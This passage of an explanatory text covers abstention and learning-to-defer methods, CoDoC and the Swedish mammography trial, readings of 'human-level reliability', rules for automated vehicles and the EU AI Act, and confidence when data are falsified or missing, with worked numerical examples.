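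The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that two older models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 54% and 43% of the questions correctly. On the remaining questions, Gemini gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 88% of the time and Claude 58%, so about 40% of all Gemini's answers and abstentions were wrong answers, compared with about 33% for Claude. Per 100 questions, Gemini scores higher if each wrong answer loses one point (about 14 to 10), but Claude scores higher if each loses three (about −56 to −67). Among current models, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate, at 79%, and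 Gemini 4 Carbon as having the lowest rate of wrong answers in place of abstentions, at 4%.

Stating in the prompt how answers will be scored changes how often a model answers, but the model follows the resulting rule only loosely. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If p is the probability of being right, answering has the higher expected score only when 2p − 1 > 0.4, which means p must exceed 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and urged truthfulness and humility. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 56% and its selective risk from 53% to 36%. A model that answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right would have had a selective risk below 30%. Simply applying a threshold to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence did slightly better than the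 full prompt, with a selective risk of 32% at the same acceptance rate. For the other two models tested, the full prompt did better.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. TruthRL rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining the model with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its acceptance rate, so an operator could not easily make it more cautious. They got better results by training a model only for accuracy and then applying a threshold to a separate confidence estimate, computed from the model's internal activity. At equal acceptance rates, this gave an average selective risk 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often made the model's own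 confidence signals worse, but refitting the separate estimator largely made up for this. A model that always guesses can therefore still be useful if a separate system decides when to withhold its answers.

### Comparing the tool with the person

Chow's rule treats the cost of not answering as known in advance. When a person takes over, that cost includes the chance that the person is wrong, which varies from case to case. If all errors cost the same and the person's time is free, the best rule is to defer when the person is more likely than the tool to be right on this particular case. A confident tool should therefore sometimes defer, and an unsure one should sometimes keep the case. Consider four claims:

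| Claim | Tool's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The tool should defer claim A to the adjuster even though it is 95% sure, perhaps because the adjuster can settle the matter by phoning the garage. It should decide claim B itself, even though that is the claim it is least sure about, because the adjuster would do even worse.

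A person's time is rarely free. If a consultation costs c, the tool should defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than c. A limit on workload leads to the same kind of rule. To find the best way of deferring at most a share b of cases, one minimises

expected error rate + λ × share of cases deferred,

where λ works like a price for the person's time. The solution is to defer when the gain exceeds λ, and to raise λ from zero until the deferred share falls to b. If the adjuster has time for two of the four claims, any λ between 0.04 and 0.10 selects C and D, for an expected total of 0.60 errors. Deferring the two claims with the lowest confidence would select B and C and give 0.75 errors.

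This calculation assumes that a person's accuracy does not depend on the number of cases they receive, which fails when reviewers are overloaded. The available reviewers can also change. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) designed a method for a changing pool of experts whose accuracy may drift, for example through fatigue. After each case, their system receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. It sometimes picks an option at random, because if it stopped consulting someone, it could not detect that the person had improved. Under several technical assumptions, they prove that the system's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average shortfall per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold.

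### Learning to defer

The best rule requires the person's chance of being right on each case, which nobody knows directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a network can learn from the person's past decisions when to defer. Each training example contains the input x, the true answer y and the person's answer m. The developer adds one output, "defer", to the usual K answers, and softmax turns the K + 1 logits into probabilities q. In use, the network picks the option with the highest probability, and if that is "defer", the case goes to the person.

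Training cannot simply minimise the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and gives no indication of which small adjustments would help. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss:

L = −log q_y − [m = y] × log q_defer

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second term falls as the network gives "defer" a higher probability, but it only applies to examples that the person got right. Suppose the true answer is "valid" and the network gives 0.5 to "valid", 0.2 to "invalid" and 0.3 to "defer". If the person was wrong, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and training raises "valid" and lowers the other two. If the person was right, the loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.3 = 1.90. This loss is lowest when "valid" and "defer" each get 0.5, so training raises "defer" and lowers "invalid".

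Over many similar cases these pressures balance. If answer k is right with probability p_k and the person is right with probability a, the lowest expected loss comes at

q_k = p_k ÷ (1 + a) and q_defer = a ÷ (1 + a).

Because every output has the same divisor, "defer" has the highest output exactly when a is greater than every p_k. With probabilities of 0.7 for "valid" and 0.3 for "invalid", and a person who is right 90% of the time, the outputs are 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47, so the network defers. The operator has to divide the output for "valid" by 1 − q_defer to recover the 0.7, because the outputs themselves are not confidence scores.

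Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is consistent, meaning that a system that minimises its expected value also makes the best possible choice between tool and person on every case. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound that shows how weak such a guarantee can be when the minimum is not reached. The bound applies to a router, the component that assigns cases to fixed experts. If the router's smooth loss is within u of the minimum, its expected cost is within 2√(C₀u) of the best possible, where C₀ is the highest possible cost of a decision. With C₀ = 1 and u = 0.01, the bound allows an excess cost of up to 0.2, or 20 extra errors per 100 cases. The guarantees also assume that future cases and the person's skill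 match the training data, so they do not cover distribution shift, noisy labels or attacks on the deferral rule.

A simpler approach is to train a classifier alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the two. It is also consistent in the ideal limit, but it can fail with a limited model. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a person who is perfect on a large, complicated group of cases, and a simple classifier that could handle only a smaller group. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and is likely to do badly on both. Training it together with the deferral rule can fit it to the smaller group and send the large group to the person.

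### Two-stage methods and CoDoC

Many operators cannot retrain the tool they use. A hospital's supplier may forbid changes to a diagnostic model, or regulators may have approved it only in its current form. Two-stage methods leave such a model as it is and learn only when to defer. The classifier therefore cannot learn to specialise, and any guarantee is relative to the best possible use of that model.

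The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind published with academic and medical partners in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023. The 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), describes the method. For each past case, CoDoC receives the diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each score, and defers to the clinicians where they are more likely to be right. Because cancers are rare, many possible thresholds perform equally well on the training cases, so CoDoC smooths the estimates to find a threshold that should also work on new cases.

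The team trained CoDoC for breast screening on 12,169 British cases, including 243 cancers, and tested it on scans from 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had cancer. In the United Kingdom, two readers examine each scan, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
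| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The setting that finds more cancers would have caught about 14 more of the 414 than the two readers did, but it would also have raised roughly 250 more false alarms. The researchers considered that increase acceptable because it was within the margin of 5 percentage points they had set for the comparison. They report that CoDoC can cut false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers, although the percentages in the table work out to a cut in false alarms of about a fifth.

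In tests on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, the team showed that no deferral rule using the model's score could have produced a significant improvement. Such a rule helps only if the score indicates where clinicians are better than the model, and the scores of those two models evidently did not indicate this well enough.

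All of these tests used past records. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical, and clinicians who receive only the deferred cases may not perform as they did when they read every scan. Researchers later applied the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, describes a system built on CoDoC that reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. The model was better at detecting early scarring and the radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, a kind of difference that deferral can use.

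### Several experts

When several people are available, the best rule compares the tool with the person most likely to be right on the case. Adding an expert can make the system less accurate in practice, although in theory it never should, because the system can ignore that expert. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier alongside simulated dog experts. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds of its own and 75% accurate on other dogs, and guessed at random on everything else. As the researchers added experts, the classifier became less accurate, and eventually so did the whole system.

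The cause is the divisor in the equations for q, which with several experts becomes 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and its closest rival 0.3. With one expert who is 80% accurate, the outputs are 0.33 and 0.17. With ten such experts they are 0.067 and 0.033, so the network has to learn a much smaller difference from the same data. Liu and colleagues address this by rewarding only one correct expert per training example, the one to whom the network already gives the highest score.

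In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object that this lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right. An expert with a small early lead may keep winning, and the system may never learn to use a rare specialist. They instead score each expert separately, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing images, this method did better than the original type of loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

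An expert may also be more useful with extra information. Suppose one adjuster is wrong on 20% of a type of claim, but on only 5% with the repair invoice, which costs the equivalent of 0.05 errors to obtain. A second adjuster is wrong on 12% with or without the invoice. The best choice is the first adjuster with the invoice, for a total of 0.10 errors per claim compared with 0.12 for the second, even though the first is less accurate without it. In the work on expert-conditional advice mentioned above, a system learns to choose the expert and the information together.

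Finally, the system can correct an expert's answer before using it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average and have a mean squared error of 10, of which this constant bias accounts for 9. Suppose also that the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 4, and that consulting the weather model adds a penalty of 1. Using the raw forecast then gives a total loss of 11, so the system does better with its own. Once the system has learned to subtract 3 degrees, the total falls to 2, and consulting the weather model is worthwhile.

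Early corrections are poor, so a useful expert may look too expensive, and a system that stops consulting the expert also stops learning how to correct the expert's answers. The method therefore allows for corrections it has not finished learning. In tests on four streams of data, its total cost was lower than that of seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The method requires the true outcome after every prediction, which is easy to get for tomorrow's temperature but much harder for an insurance claim that nobody investigates further.

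## What it means to be as reliable as a human

A deferral rule compares the tool with the person one case at a time. Before relying on this arrangement, an operator also has to decide whether it is good enough overall. The usual standard is human-level reliability, which means that the tool, alone or with its human partner, must do at least as well as people on the same cases by a stated measure. The choice of measure matters because the same tool can match people by one measure and fall far behind them by another.

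### Five readings

Someone who asks for a tool "as reliable as a human" may want any of five things:

- Equal average accuracy: the tool makes no more errors than people do.
- Non-inferiority: the tool is worse than people by less than a margin fixed in advance, and the test is large enough to show it.
- Equal performance on rare, costly errors: the tool misses no more cancers, or pays no more fraudulent claims, whatever its total number of errors.
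- Equal knowledge of its own errors: low confidence picks out the tool's wrong answers at least as well as people's doubts pick out theirs.
- A pair at least as good as the person alone: the tool may be worse than people, provided that people with the tool do no worse than people without it.

Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000 claims are invalid, and the insurer is choosing between a new tool, A, and its current tool, B. Tool B makes 115 errors if it decides every claim. When either tool defers its 200 least certain claims, the adjuster gets 30 of them wrong.

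| | People alone | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 1,000 claims | 80 | 70 | 115 |
| Invalid claims paid, out of 100 | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| Own errors found among the 200 least certain answers | 50 of 80 | 14 of 70 | 75 of 115 |
| Errors by the tool and the adjuster together | – | 86 | 70 |

Tool A has the best average accuracy but pays half of the invalid claims. If paying an invalid claim costs ten times as much as refusing a valid one, people's errors cost 260 units, Tool A's cost 520 and Tool B's cost 250. Tool B is therefore the cheapest of the three, even though it makes the most errors. Tool A's errors cost less than people's only if paying an invalid claim costs less than 1.33 times as much as refusing a valid one.

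Tool A's confidence scores are also useless for deferral, since the least certain fifth of its answers contains only a fifth of its errors. The answers it keeps include 56 errors, and the adjuster makes more errors on the deferred claims than the tool would have. Together, the tool and the adjuster make more errors than either would alone. Tool B falls short on average accuracy but would still be the better purchase.

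Non-inferiority depends on the size of the test as well as on the error rates. Let d be the tool's error rate minus people's. The tool passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for d lies below the margin. With n cases for each side, the interval is roughly

d ± 1.96 × √([e_tool(1 − e_tool) + e_people(1 − e_people)] ÷ n),

where e is an error rate. Take a margin of 2 percentage points. A tool that makes 7 errors in 100 cases, against 8 in 100 for people, fails, because the data are compatible with a tool that is 6.3 points worse. A tool with an error rate of 8.5% over 10,000 cases, against 8% for people, passes with an upper limit of 1.3 points, although it made more errors. The margin is a judgement about how much harm is worth accepting in exchange for something else, usually speed or cheaper labour. An operator who compares each new tool with the previous one, instead of with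 people, can let several acceptable losses add up to an unacceptable one.

The pair standard has a stricter version. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity as

L_pair < min(L_person, L_tool),

where L is the average loss on a set of cases with known answers. Tool B and the adjuster achieve it, with 70 errors against 80 and 115. A pair can match the person and still fall well short of this. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

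Ferrario and colleagues doubt that even complementarity should be the standard by itself. It is a relative measure, so a poor tool and an unskilled person can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. An overall gain can also hide a loss in one group: the insurer's pair could make 20 fewer errors than people on city claims but 10 more on village claims, for a net reduction of 10. Measuring complementarity also requires the true answers, so it describes past cases and doesn't show whether the advantage will survive a change in the data. They would treat a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence for trusting a pair, alongside its stability after updates and the competence of its users.

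### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested several of these interpretations together. It compared radiologists using software with radiologists working without it on a rare and serious error, using a non-inferiority margin. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the design in an interim safety analysis.

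In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, and the second could see the first one's opinion. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. For scores of 8 and above, radiologists looked at the images first without help and then with the software's marks on suspicious areas. Examinations that the software could not process went to standard double reading.

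The score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer, because its scale places about a tenth of examinations at each level. Earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues found that the top tenth contains 87–90% of the cancers that screening finds and 45% of those it misses. More than half of the missed cancers are therefore among the examinations that would now get only one reader.

If a tenth of examinations get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a cut of 45%. In the first 80,033 women, the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell from 83,231 to 46,345, or by 44.3%. The question was whether fewer readings would harm patients.

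The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group, weighing missed cancers against the reduction in work.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
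|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (roughly 82 against 93), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 1.20 limit, so the new procedure passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. A smaller trial with the same ratio would have had a wider interval and failed.

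The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Finding more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm therefore raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The gain held for invasive cancers, which is somewhat reassuring.

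The trial is good evidence for the pair standard in the setting it covered. Every examination was read by at least one radiologist, so the results do not show how the software would perform alone. All the images came from one make of machine, at four sites in south-west Sweden, and nobody tested the procedure on altered images.

### Which human?

The human standard in the Swedish trial was reading by two people, which is more demanding than reading by a single radiologist. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. A hospital with less experienced staff would be comparing the software with a different human standard.

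A group can be much more reliable than one person. If three adjusters are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 98.2% of the time. A tool that matches one adjuster would make more than four times as many errors as that panel.

Driving regulators have argued for years about which driver an automated vehicle should be compared with. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on British safety principles, lists three standards that the Law Commissions considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the department treats "careful and competent" as a higher standard.

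In an invented example, careful drivers have one crash per million miles, and impaired drivers, who account for 5% of all miles, have ten. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 crashes per million miles, 45% higher than the careful drivers' rate. An automated vehicle with 1.2 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Replacing every driver with it would reduce crashes by 17%, but replacing only careful taxi drivers would increase crashes on those miles by 20%. The right human comparison therefore also depends on whom the tool will replace.

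The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with both problems. Section 2 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. Automated vehicles that replaced only the sober taxi drivers would fail both tests.

The draft principles describe careful and competent driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and set no target for crashes. The Department for Transport argues that early deployments will be too small to support statistical conclusions. For deaths, the arithmetic supports this. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the American rate as about one traffic death per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of driving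 300 million miles without a death, so it takes about that many death-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse. In the research that the department cites, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025, with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries, but it doesn't establish how often the cars make the rarest and worst errors.

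The department also has trouble measuring human driving performance. Crash records from some British police forces have been unreliable, which weakens local comparisons. The department's draft principles therefore require human driving data to come from comparable places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

### What the law requires now

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted its first common rules for fully automated driving, listed as UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to UN News (2026), automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's, and manufacturers must audit their safety management, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it on the road. The regulation does not specify how to establish what a competent and careful driver would do. Britain proposed that manufacturers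 explain their own method, which could use a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act sets no human benchmark. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to falsified training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 15 does not mention falsified calibration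 data, but its general cybersecurity requirement would presumably cover it.

A system could comply with both articles and still be less accurate than the people it replaces, as long as its accuracy counts as appropriate. A system that is more accurate than people on average would still break the law if nobody could override it.

Most of these duties do not yet bind anyone. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start, and postponed them. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses with a later deadline. The position in early December 2026 is:

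| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| UK safety principles for automated vehicles | In draft; section 2 of the Act is not in force, and Parliament must approve the principles |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted; a UN official expects it to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15, stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15, AI built into regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
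| EU AI Act, duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies now |

The EU dates come from Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), and the expected UN date comes from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining British legislation.

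### The standard on corrupted data

None of these rules establishes what "human-level" should mean when the data are false. The insurer's 1,000 claims include the 100 forgeries that Tool B accepts with unchanged confidence. On these 1,000 claims, the tool and the adjuster together make 125 errors and are right 87.5% of the time. People alone are right on 92% of clean claims, so the pair appears to fall short by 4.5 percentage points.

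That comparison is unfair to the tool, because the forgeries would fool some people too. Suppose people working alone would misread 30 of the 100 falsified claims and 8% of the other 900. They would make 30 + 72 = 102 errors and be right on 89.8% of the claims, so the pair would be 2.3 percentage points less accurate than people alone.

| With 100 falsified claims | People alone | Pair, confidence unchanged | Pair, confidence falls below the threshold |
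|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on falsified claims | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Errors on the other 900 | 72 | 65 | 65 |
| Total errors | 102 | 125 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The pair still does better than people on the untouched claims, so the entire shortfall comes from the forgeries. If the tool's confidence falls and all the forgeries go to the adjuster, the pair's accuracy drops from 93% to 90.5%. That still meets the human standard, because people alone are right on only 89.8% of claims.

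The baseline also changes how many falsified claims it takes for the pair to make more errors than people alone. With no falsified claims, the pair makes ten fewer errors. Each falsified claim adds 0.55 errors to the pair's total and 0.22 to that of people alone, so the pair does worse when 0.55f > 10 + 0.22f, where f is the number of falsified claims. That threshold is 31 claims. If people erred no more often on falsified claims than on genuine ones, it would be 19.

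An operator therefore has to measure the human baseline on the same corrupted data, rather than rely on past accuracy on clean records. The insurer could plant known forgeries among ordinary claims and give a random sample to adjusters who cannot see the tool's answers, much as the Swedish trial kept a control group without AI.

Showing the tool and the adjusters the same files may still favour people. A fraudster who knows that a tool reads the claims will design forgeries to fool it, and adjusters may find those easy to spot. If the insurer had no tool, the same fraudster would try to fool the adjusters instead and might succeed with more than 30% of them. The fairest test would give an attacker equal time and money against each side, but that is much harder to arrange.

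The relative standard can also be too lenient. If the forgeries fooled people 60 times out of 100, people alone would make 132 errors and the pair would meet the standard with 125, even though the insurer would pay dozens of fraudulent claims. An operator who can't afford that also needs an absolute limit on costly errors.

### One error, repeated everywhere

One objection to human parity is that people and a tool can have the same average error rate but distribute their errors differently. Suppose each of an insurer's 50 adjusters has a 30% chance of missing any copy of a certain forgery, independently of the others. A single tool has a 30% chance of being unable to detect that forgery. Over many kinds of forgery, both miss 30%. But of 100 copies of one forgery, the adjusters miss about 30, while the tool misses all or none. A person's lapses vary with fatigue and interruptions, as Sánchez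 points out, whereas software typically gives the same output for the same input.

However, people's errors are less independent than the example assumes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's decisions agreed more with other people's than with a machine's. People often use similar information and process it in similar ways, so adding a machine to a human process can catch errors that a second person would repeat.

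Their own procedure has a person and a machine decide independently, and calls in a second person only when the two disagree. If a person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and all errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m] × h.

For the insurer's adjusters (h = 0.92) and Tool B (m = 0.885), the procedure gives 97.7% accuracy, close to the 98.2% of a three-person vote. It uses 1.18 human readings per claim, compared with 2.15 for a vote that calls the third person only to break a tie. On six real datasets, for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, Berger and colleagues found that the procedure beat the three-person vote by up to 10 percentage points and saved 28–44% of the human decisions.

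The benefit shrinks when the person and the machine make the same mistakes, and it can vanish on corrupted data even when they don't. On the insurer's forgeries, the adjuster is right 70% of the time and the tool 40%. The formula then gives 65.8% for a majority vote of two adjusters and the tool, which is worse than one adjuster alone, while a vote of three adjusters gives 78.4%. So the objection has force against a tool that an attacker has learned to fool. A developer can correct a shared error everywhere with one update, but only after someone has noticed it.

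### Human reliability over long runs

alyssavance raises a different worry, that benchmarks measure average performance when many jobs depend on the worst case. If a driver makes about 100 decisions per mile, one death per 100 million miles means one fatal decision in 10 billion. The best image models of 2022 misread about one handwritten digit in 1,000, and a text generator built for reliability by the research group Redwood Research failed about once in 33,000 outputs. By this count people were several hundred thousand times more reliable than the better of the two.

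The calculation is deliberately rough, and readers of the essay found problems with it. Some pointed out that counting every decision as a chance of death makes people look more reliable than they are at any one judgement, because a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. A classifier gets only one attempt at each digit. Others pointed out that roads, vehicles and surgical procedures have developed to allow for human mistakes, so engineers deserve part of the credit.

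That second reply supports the worry as much as it answers it, because safeguards built around human mistakes may do little against the different mistakes a tool makes. A claims department may have a good check for the errors tired adjusters make but none for a document that only software misreads.

Automated driving has improved since 2022, as Waymo's record shows. One reader suggested that a digit classifier could reach one error in a million or better by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images. But abstention would not stop falsified images that the model classifies with high confidence, and at one error in a million, even a handful of them would account for most of the errors.

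### Military decision support

The deepest disagreement about human parity is in military writing, which deals with settings that are often new and enemies who try to deceive. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) accepts past accuracy as a reason to trust software that identifies enemy vehicles. An operator can check its answers, at least in principle, and a developer can retrain the model if they are wrong. But he argues that past accuracy is a poor basis for trusting a prediction of what the enemy intends. Nobody can know the truth in advance, and it may stay in dispute afterwards, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data.

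*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) gives the example of a sensor network that detects armoured vehicles too far apart for defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. They might be a feint, or they might be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. A high score on past formations would be little evidence of how well a tool would interpret one that the enemy had arranged to mislead the observer.

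*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) adds the problem of distribution shift. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia. The paper also cites research showing that few tactical models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds in its summary of the paper's argument that combat data are scarce and that deception can skew them.

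Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. Probasco and colleagues compare it to a fair coin, whose next flip can't be predicted from any number of past flips. A person and a tool that predict the coin will both be right half the time, so their accuracy can't be used to decide which is more useful. They can still differ in how well they estimate their own chance of error. A tool that reports 50% confidence is safer to rely on than one that reports 90%, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

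Pfaff proposes judging people and machines as a group by their "fit" with their surroundings. A commander would ask whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly, helps produce plausible explanations, and uses feedback to improve its decisions over time. He also borrows an argument that the most reliable AI can be the most dangerous, because people stop checking it.

Fit is a reasonable demand, but corrupted data is still a problem because feedback about an enemy comes largely from watching that enemy, who can fake a success as easily as a threat. Commanders' own predictions of enemy intent are just as hard to validate, so the lack of validation doesn't favour people by default. Exercises could set staffs with and without the tool against the same opponent, who would be free to deceive both. This would apply the pair standard to corrupted data, though only for the kinds of deception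 the exercise included. Consistent with this limited view of reliability, CSET recommends that commanders authorise a system for a stated time, place and context, and that units renew their certification regularly.

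## Confidence when data are missing

A patient's record can lack a blood test even when nobody has lied or made a mistake. The tool still returns a confidence score, but the score's accuracy depends on why the test is missing.

### Three ways data go missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples. They are missing at random if the gap depends only on information in the record, as when a clinic tests only people over 50 and records everyone's age. They are missing not at random if the gap depends on the missing value itself, even among patients whose records otherwise look the same.

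Suppose the risk of a disease is 90% if a blood marker is high and 10% if it is normal, and half of all patients have a high marker. If the laboratory loses tests at random, the risk for an untested patient is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

A tool that fills the empty field with "normal" reports a 10% probability of disease. This amounts to 90% confidence in "no disease", but that answer is correct half the time.

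Now suppose doctors skip the test mainly in patients who look well, so that only 20% of the untested have a high marker. The right figure becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Filling in "normal" now happens to be less wrong. A tool that assumes untested patients resemble tested ones does worse. If doctors test half of all patients, 80% of the tested must have a high marker, so the tool reports 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

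| Risk for an untested patient | Tests lost at random | Tests skipped in patients who look well |
|---|---|---|
| Right figure | 50% | 26% |
| Tool fills in "normal" | 10% | 10% |
| Tool assumes untested patients resemble tested ones | 50% | 74% |

In the bottom right cell, the tool answers "disease" with 74% confidence and is right 26% of the time.

If doctors noted who looked well and tested some of those patients anyway, the tool could compare them with the untested patients who also looked well, and the error would shrink or vanish. Skipping the test for patients who look well can therefore be harmless or badly misleading, depending on what else is in the record. Data missing not at random mislead most because the recorded values give no sign of the problem. The marker results on file would be identical whether 20% or 80% of the untested patients had a high marker. Only outside information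 can show the true share, such as later diagnoses of the untested patients or a blood test for a few of them.

### How far confidence should fall

As evidence is lost, confidence should fall towards the base rate, which is how often the answer is right in cases missing the same evidence. In the example, the best answer is right 90% of the time with the blood test and 50% or 74% of the time without it, depending on why the test is missing. Losing misleading evidence may raise confidence in a single case, but confidence should not rise on average.

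Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, state that when the evidence changes, a model's confidence should change by as much as its chance of being right. A model can be calibrated in the ordinary sense without meeting this requirement, by reporting its average accuracy every time, however much evidence it has.

To test the principle, the researchers gave four language models the same problems with different parts of the evidence included. Some were clinical cases with or without the examination, scans and laboratory results. Others were questions that require information from three separate paragraphs. The researchers estimated the chance of success from ten sampled answers, and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to answering now instead of seeking more information.

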